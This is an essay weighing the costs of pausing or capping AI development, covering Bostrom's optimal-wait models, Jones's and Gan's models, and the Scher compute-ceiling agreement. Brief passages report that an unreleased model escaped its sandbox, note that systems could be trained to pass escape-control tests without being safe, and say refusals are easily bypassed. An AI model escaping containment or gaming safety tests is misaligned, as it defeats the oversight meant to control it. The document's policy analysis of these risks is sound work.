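Bostrom's second model allows waiting. Each year, one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes, while safety research cuts the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage, g. Let p be the risk at the start, r = −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best wait in years is

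t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. In words, people should wait as long as another year of research saves more of them from the launch than die during that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the time to launch comes when it has dropped to about 19%. Another year would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die while waiting, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch.

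The table gives the best wait, in years, from this formula.

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% | Falls 10% | Falls 20% | Falls 50% | Falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk, so there is little reason to keep waiting. When it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

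The 2.5% death rate is too high for the first decade or two, so the model exaggerates the harm of waiting over that period. The model assumes that a child is as likely to die this year as a pensioner. About 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.8%, and that rate will rise only gradually as the people now alive grow older. At a death rate of 1%, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 17 years instead of nine.

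Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the nine-year wait to 11, because centuries of extra life count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. But discounting shortens the wait if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. If that life were twice as good, the best wait would be about nine years without discounting and under seven with it, because someone who discounts the future wants the better life to start sooner.

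### When to pause, and how a pause can fail

Safety research may speed up once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it.

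The Scher agreement would do nearly the opposite by stopping development well before such a system exists. Its supporters can reply that a late pause requires developers to recognise the dangerous system in time and keep it contained while they study it. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in August 2026, so successful containment is a lot to assume.

Medical progress during the wait would also change the answer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Treatments from specialised AI or faster trials would therefore recover some of the benefits lost under a ceiling and, if they saved enough lives, make a longer ceiling worthwhile.

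Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would help. An exemption for national security could push AI into military programmes with less oversight. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and a short moratorium might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its own lead to pause, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities for them, so nobody can calculate how much they reduce its expected benefit.

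### Objections to the model

These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Suppose a successful launch had only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with the 40 they would have had anyway. Their average would be 53.6 years. Under the simple model, the launch would still be worth a 25% risk of extinction, though few people would take that risk.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The limit would still be 50% if success only doubled the remaining 40 years of life. But the best time to launch depends more on the assumed lifespan. If people lived 80 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the best wait would rise from nine years to nearly 16.

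Later centuries of life might also be worth less than the first few decades. Bostrom tests this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. At his medium setting, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%. A stronger version holds that a life is more or less complete at 70, and he accepts that this would make much longer delays best. He rejects it partly because, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it provides very little evidence about how anyone would value their 900th year.

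The averaging also creates a moral problem. The model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies, with a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, after which the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so both count as improvements in the model, even though most people would call the second an atrocity.

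A defender could reply that everyone's life expectancy rises, because nobody knows beforehand who will be in the 3% and so everyone faces the same gamble. But a surgeon still needs the patient's consent, and a developer who launches superintelligence would be risking the lives of 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse. The lack of consent seems a stronger objection than the one about 1,400 years, because better numbers wouldn't remove it.

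### Do future people count?

Bostrom's model also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born, which he acknowledges and postpones to later work. In 2003 he had included them and reached a very different conclusion, that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He reasoned that if civilisation could last for billions of years, a 10-million-year delay would lose at most about 1% of its future, while extinction would lose all of it.

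Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that extinction would lose vastly more potential lives than delay would. By its most cautious estimate, over ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies.

The table applies both views to a ten-year delay when the risk of extinction starts at 20%.

| Who counts | How much the delay must reduce the risk |
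|---|---|
| People now alive, if 2.5% die each year | No reduction is enough |
| People now alive, if 1% die each year | From 20% to about 12% |
| Everyone who could ever live | By about one in 100 million |

In the first row, 22% of people die during the wait, which is more than the launch would kill on average. The last row depends on humanity having an immense future. Someone who expects humanity to last only another thousand years would want a reduction of about one percentage point to justify a ten-year delay.

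The two papers are consistent, since Bostrom had already said in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. The disagreement is about whether it is bad for a person never to exist. On one view it can't be, because there is nobody for it to be bad for. On the other, the world ending this century would be an enormous loss, even if nobody were left to experience it.

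### How much is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence could also make people richer. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Running it for another year is worthwhile if

chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

The average American values a year of life at around $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. The left side is then 6%, which is below 10%, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, they value life more compared with extra consumption, and society should stop running the AI when that multiple reaches 10.

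How soon society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to end up consuming 55 times as much. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all in either case.

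Jones then considers a single gamble, in which the risk comes all at once. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting. A higher γ means extra consumption loses value faster.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can make people better off only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower risk of death from disease can make up for another risk of death more easily than money can. Lost medical benefits are therefore probably the strongest reason against a ceiling.

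Jones also tried giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk fell to 3.1% if lives stayed the same length, but rose to 91% if they doubled, because every later generation would live longer too. This appears to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, but in Jones's model society either uses the AI or never does. If a delay could make the AI safer, later generations would get their longer lives anyway, and only the people who died in the meantime would miss out. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen.

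In his models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people feel it is worse, which could justify accepting less risk.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build the AI and asks how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. In most of the cases he tries, it is at least 1% of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions mostly combine a very low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

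A ceiling would also give up output for safety. If it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, valuing that reduction at $100,000 per person would justify losing roughly 12% of GDP a year for a decade. The rough estimates given earlier for the output a ceiling might cost were 0.66% and almost 20%, so it may or may not be worth its cost.

The same comparison can be made in lives. One percentage point of extinction risk among 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths. In the earlier illustration, which allowed for the chance that AI wouldn't help, each year of delay led to 9 million deaths. At that rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about nine years. If AI could prevent all 170,000 deaths that occur each day, the same reduction would justify only about 16 months. Both figures ignore how long the people saved would live, the factor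 that drives Bostrom's results.

### Pacing models from late 2026

Amodei's proposal to pace AI development prompted several models of shorter delays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's scenario, including a 75% chance of catastrophe and a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. These numbers are judgments, and other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

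In this model, some danger comes from each step to a stronger system and some from every month that the current system is in use. A pause removes only the first kind. It lowers the total risk if

what safety research learns × the danger still ahead > the danger of standing still

Pausing at the start helps a lot, because the current system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. A 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. After about month 16, pausing with safety research at its usual level makes things worse, because the current system is already very dangerous and there is little further danger to prevent.

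Gan therefore favours an earlier pause than Bostrom, who would wait because he expects safety research to work better on more advanced systems. In Gan's model, the earliest start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. But Gan's earliest pause begins once AI has fully automated software engineering, so this result doesn't support stopping much weaker systems.

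Chip factories would probably keep working during a pause, so a developer would resume with more computing power, which can reduce the risk. In Gan's model, even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the developer would spend less time at each dangerous level. That result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If fast steps are more dangerous, the extra chips could make a pause harmful, one of the failures Bostrom lists.

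Extra chips also make cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes two countries that have agreed to pause, with one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six, which leaves the leader little time to respond. The countries have to pay for increasingly close inspection, which after about 19 months costs more than cooperation is worth to them. The agreement could last about 32 months if inspection cost half as much, but the countries wouldn't agree to pause at all if it cost twice as much. These numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that a ceiling lasting decades would need cheap inspection or a limit on the number of chips.

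*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar problem between two companies whose AI systems can run ahead of what safety research can handle. In the pattern of cooperation it proposes, firms that are level with each other pause while they are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race once they are too far ahead. A pause may therefore need to start early for firms to keep to it. Both firms might also race from the beginning, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

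A laboratory could expand safety research by reducing service to customers instead of delaying new systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a case where a laboratory moves chips from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, so no new system arrives late. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%.

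A stricter plan in Gan's first paper puts all computing power into safety research for a year. Development then follows its original course, a year late, and safety research gets any computing power that development doesn't need. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the main scenario. The plan loses only 13% of the value of services over five years, but customers get no services for the first 30 months. A commercial laboratory could hardly survive such a gap without public money, and a hospital that relied on its models would have to replace them.

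### The people who would wait

A delay affects people differently, which an average doesn't show. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, while someone who expects to live another ten should want to wait about four months. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

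Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argues that delay gravely harms people alive now. This is hard to dispute for those already seriously ill. A treatment that arrives five years late can't help a patient with two years to live, and the safety of later generations doesn't compensate that patient.

But people who have suffered from such a delay, or expect to, don't all want AI to move faster. Amodei still wants to slow AI down, despite losing his father a few years before a cure arrived. Pierson, who carries a mutation linked to cancer, wrote in The Atlantic in June 2026 that she would rather wait.

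Bostrom's formula includes only a person's own life expectancy, but people also care about what happens to their children and friends. A dying grandparent might want a slower launch to protect a grandchild, who might want a faster one in the hope of saving the grandparent. Pierson can accept the extra danger for herself, but a ceiling would impose the same wait on patients who would choose differently. An early launch would likewise impose the risk of extinction on people who would rather wait.

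## Why can prevention not promise that every benefit survives?

People who want to prevent superintelligence make either a modest promise, that people can have most of what they want from AI without it, or a strong one, that people would lose nothing of value.

Aguirre, who wants to block superintelligence and develop tool AI instead, comes close to promising both that every benefit will survive and that almost every benefit will. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the chapter "Engineering the future" opens by offering "all of the benefits without the risks". A later heading promises only "(almost) everything humanity wants", and the text below it concludes that "we may lose surprisingly little". The front page of the essay's website advertises "The benefits of AI without unacceptable risks", which could mean either. Aguirre doesn't defend the stronger promise. He accepts that cures will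 take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost".

The strong promise fails if even one benefit has no substitute. If 100 future discoveries each had an independent 95% chance of being produced by some other route, a ceiling would prevent five of them on average, so the modest promise would hold. But the chance of losing none would be only about 0.6%.

Aguirre's three main arguments for the modest promise are that people have barely begun to use existing systems, that many of the most capable systems are narrow, and that the world already has plenty of experts who could do more with better tools. Weather forecasts and the Nairobi clinics support the first two fairly well. The third is weaker, because experts are scarce outside popular fields. A disease that affects 500 people may have no full-time researcher anywhere to use the tool. If an AI system could do the research itself, its developer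 could run another copy to study that disease.

Whether the modest promise holds also depends on which systems a policy stops. The promise is about living without superintelligence, but a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP would stop far weaker systems too. Aguirre's promise is easier to keep because his cap is higher. Under the lower ceiling, people would probably keep most of the benefits in weather forecasting and driving but few in unsupervised office work. The evidence therefore supports the modest promise for a short pause or a high cap, but not for every field over several decades.

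### Benefits that need the forbidden skills

An AI system that could find treatments on its own would have to choose a promising question, design experiments, write software to analyse the results and change course when the results were surprising. AI researchers need nearly all the same skills. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before any system can automate AI research. Either rule would probably exclude a system that could run a whole research programme on Alzheimer's disease, even if it were used for nothing else.

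A developer could train such a system to refuse requests about AI research. But Barnett's definition also includes models that someone could make dangerous by modifying them, and Scher and colleagues point out that people can bypass the refusals of today's models fairly easily. Specialised tools may be enough for Alzheimer's disease, but nobody can promise they will be enough for every disease.

Nobody can list all the discoveries at stake, either. In 1895, the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a glass tube when he noticed rays that could travel through solid objects. If governments had banned such experiments in 1890, no one could have named pictures of broken bones among the losses. To promise that every benefit survives, supporters of a ceiling would need a substitute for every discovery that no one has thought of yet.

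The possibility of unknown discoveries is a good reason not to guarantee that every benefit would survive a ceiling, but it is a poor reason to oppose the ceiling, because it doesn't show how much would be lost. More capable AI might never discover anything as useful as X-rays, and it might cause harms that nobody can list.

### Safety margins and research bans

Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so a cautious limit will probably stop some harmless models. Suppose regulators believe that danger begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. If they accept only a 5% chance of setting the limit too high, they will set it at about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But there is a 50% chance that danger begins above 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it does, the limit would stop every training run between 1 and 22 times its size, even though all of them would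 be harmless.

From its first day, the Scher agreement would let people keep running DeepSeek-V3, on the assumption that the model is safe enough. But a government that wanted to train a new model of the same size for Swahili speakers would be over the limit and need an exemption. Waiting for better evidence might not help. Barnett warns that governments may learn where the danger begins only after they have passed that point.

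The research ban would also apply to training methods that specialised AI could use. Today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. Scher and colleagues infer from this that much more efficient training methods exist, and they want to stop anyone from finding them, because such methods could let people train dangerous models on a few chips. But efficient methods could be especially useful for rare diseases, where researchers may have records from only a few hundred patients. The draft's permission for medical research probably wouldn't cover these methods, because they would improve general-purpose models too.

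The ban covers doing, funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. It also covers better ways to manufacture AI chips. Some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, so people who never use AI could lose a little too. Scientists whose work is close to what is prohibited might avoid research that the draft allows, since inspectors could interview them and track their employment, and misjudging what is allowed could lead to severe penalties.

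### People who die during the wait

Aguirre argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". Whether that is true depends on how long they wait. At about 62 million deaths a year, roughly 1.5% of the people now alive would die during a two-year wait, about 7% during a ten-year wait, and more than a fifth during a thirty-year wait.

Superintelligence would not have saved everyone who dies during a pause, but later discoveries cannot help those it would have saved. "Almost everyone" is fair for a short pause but fits poorly with the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, unless Aguirre is also counting people who haven't been born yet.

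### Losing services that people already use

A ceiling that comes too late could take away existing services as well as future ones. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments can't solve the problem by ordering its deletion. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an honest developer couldn't prove to a foreign government that no copy remained. Governments would therefore have to control inference.

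Barnett describes two ways to prevent forbidden uses of AI. Inspectors could look for those uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to watch even small clusters. A clinic might run an open model on its own machine so that patient records never leave the building. Under these controls, the clinic might have to let inspectors monitor the machine, switch to an approved model or stop using AI.

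The Scher draft also lets its technical body restrict how fast chips run and how quickly they exchange data. These limits would make banned training harder but could also slow permitted services. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Some existing models may already be close to needing such controls, since, according to Amodei, AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If any of those systems meets Barnett's definition, a ceiling adopted in December 2026 would have to restrict inference from the start.

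The timing of a ceiling therefore involves a trade-off. An early ceiling prevents more new systems but leaves people freer to use the old ones. If the ceiling comes later, more progress happens first, but hospitals and businesses may by then have reorganised their work around AI and would suffer more from losing it.

### Why accept the loss?

Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They also expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept this because they think a race towards superintelligence is even riskier. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. By comparison, the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions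 of times fewer people.

This argument is persuasive for someone who believes the risk is near 10% and the agreement would remove most of it. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably refuse to give up decades of medical progress. The comparison with a race also leaves out the options in between, such as a slower pace or a five-year pause, which would sacrifice fewer benefits.

### Unrestricted development can't promise the benefits either

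A catastrophe would end the benefits of AI. Aguirre adds that even the most promising medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. The benefits might also go to very few people. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, with no guarantee that they would share it.

The fair comparison is therefore between two uncertain paths. For example, a patient may need a treatment that doesn't exist yet. The chances for each step in this example are invented.

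| | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the treatment in time | 60% | 30% |
| No catastrophe happens first | 90% | 98% |
| The patient can get the treatment | 70% | 70% |
| All three | 38% | 21% |

The ceiling lowers her chance of treatment by 17 percentage points. An analyst would put the loss at 100 points if they assumed that unrestricted AI would certainly save her and that a ceiling would certainly prevent it. The ceiling also raises her chance of avoiding a catastrophe by eight points, but that gain belongs in the separate count of harms avoided.

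A ceiling could also make access less equal. Under the Scher draft, countries that stayed outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips from its members. Scher and colleagues add that members could go further and stop those countries from using AI models over the internet. People there would then lose services that remained available elsewhere.

The ceiling might also fail to keep people safe. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could secretly build superintelligence despite the agreement. The world would then have given up years of benefits without avoiding the danger.

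Aguirre nevertheless thinks waiting is better, because people could still build superintelligence later but could not undo an extinction. This argument is strong for benefits that will still matter in a hundred years, but much weaker for treatments that people need now. It also assumes that governments would lift the ceiling once they could do so safely.

### Rules that would reduce the loss

Governments could preserve more of the benefits by designing a ceiling carefully, but most ways of doing this would make the ceiling less safe or harder to enforce.

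Exemptions would help most with specialised models that exceed the compute limit but pose little danger. The Scher draft would also let its technical body presume that some training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is acceptable, for instance in medical technology, so developers would not have to argue every case from scratch. Inspectors would then have to distinguish medical models from general-purpose models with a medical label. A language model trained on medical journals would also learn to reason about many other subjects. An exemption limited to models trained on data such as scans or protein sequences would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude the language models that advise patients, and someone might still use a protein model to design a pathogen.

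Regular reviews could reduce the safety margin as researchers learn more. The Scher draft lets the technical body test models trained below the limit, and it requires a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change a limit immediately for 30 days, but only if waiting would create a security risk. Because tightening a limit is much more likely to meet that condition, this power would rarely help to relax one.

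Governments have a good reason to make the limit harder to relax. They can raise it later if it turns out to be too low, but if they raise it too far and someone trains a dangerous model, nobody can verify that every copy is gone. They could raise it in small steps and test the new models after each one, which would recover some benefits slowly at a modest risk. They could also agree that the limit rises automatically unless they renew it. That would prevent a needless limit from lasting through neglect, but if renewal required both American and Chinese consent, either country could raise the limit by refusing to renew it.

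Clear conditions for lifting the ceiling would make it less likely to become permanent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" as conditions, but doesn't define how much of either is enough. A minority of scientists could therefore delay the decision for decades, or a government could announce a consensus that doesn't exist.

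A more precise condition might require that several independent teams try and fail to make a system escape human control. People could more easily agree whether a system had passed, but developers could train their systems to pass the test without making them safe in other situations. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the ceiling. Such conditions could prevent real harm, but they would also delay the benefits even after researchers had solved the technical problem.

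Public funding for substitutes would probably reduce safety least. Aguirre proposes a national programme of AI for science, run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Governments could also pay for things that better AI wouldn't provide by itself, such as a market for new antibiotics. They would need to start before the ceiling took effect, because large collections of health data take decades to become useful. The drawbacks are the expense and some risk that people would misuse better biological tools. Governments can't fund a substitute for a discovery that nobody has imagined. Even a cheap substitute fails if nobody pays for enough of it, as the vitamin A capsules in India showed.

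Funding could also reduce the harm from controls on inference. With secure monitoring built into the chips, inspectors could check remotely what the chips were doing, and more people could keep their own machines. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this technology would take two to five years to develop. But their draft agreement also allows for a remote off switch, which the American and Chinese governments could use together on any chip in the agreement's territory. Even if the clinic could run AI on its own machines and keep its patient records in the building, these two foreign governments could turn that AI off.
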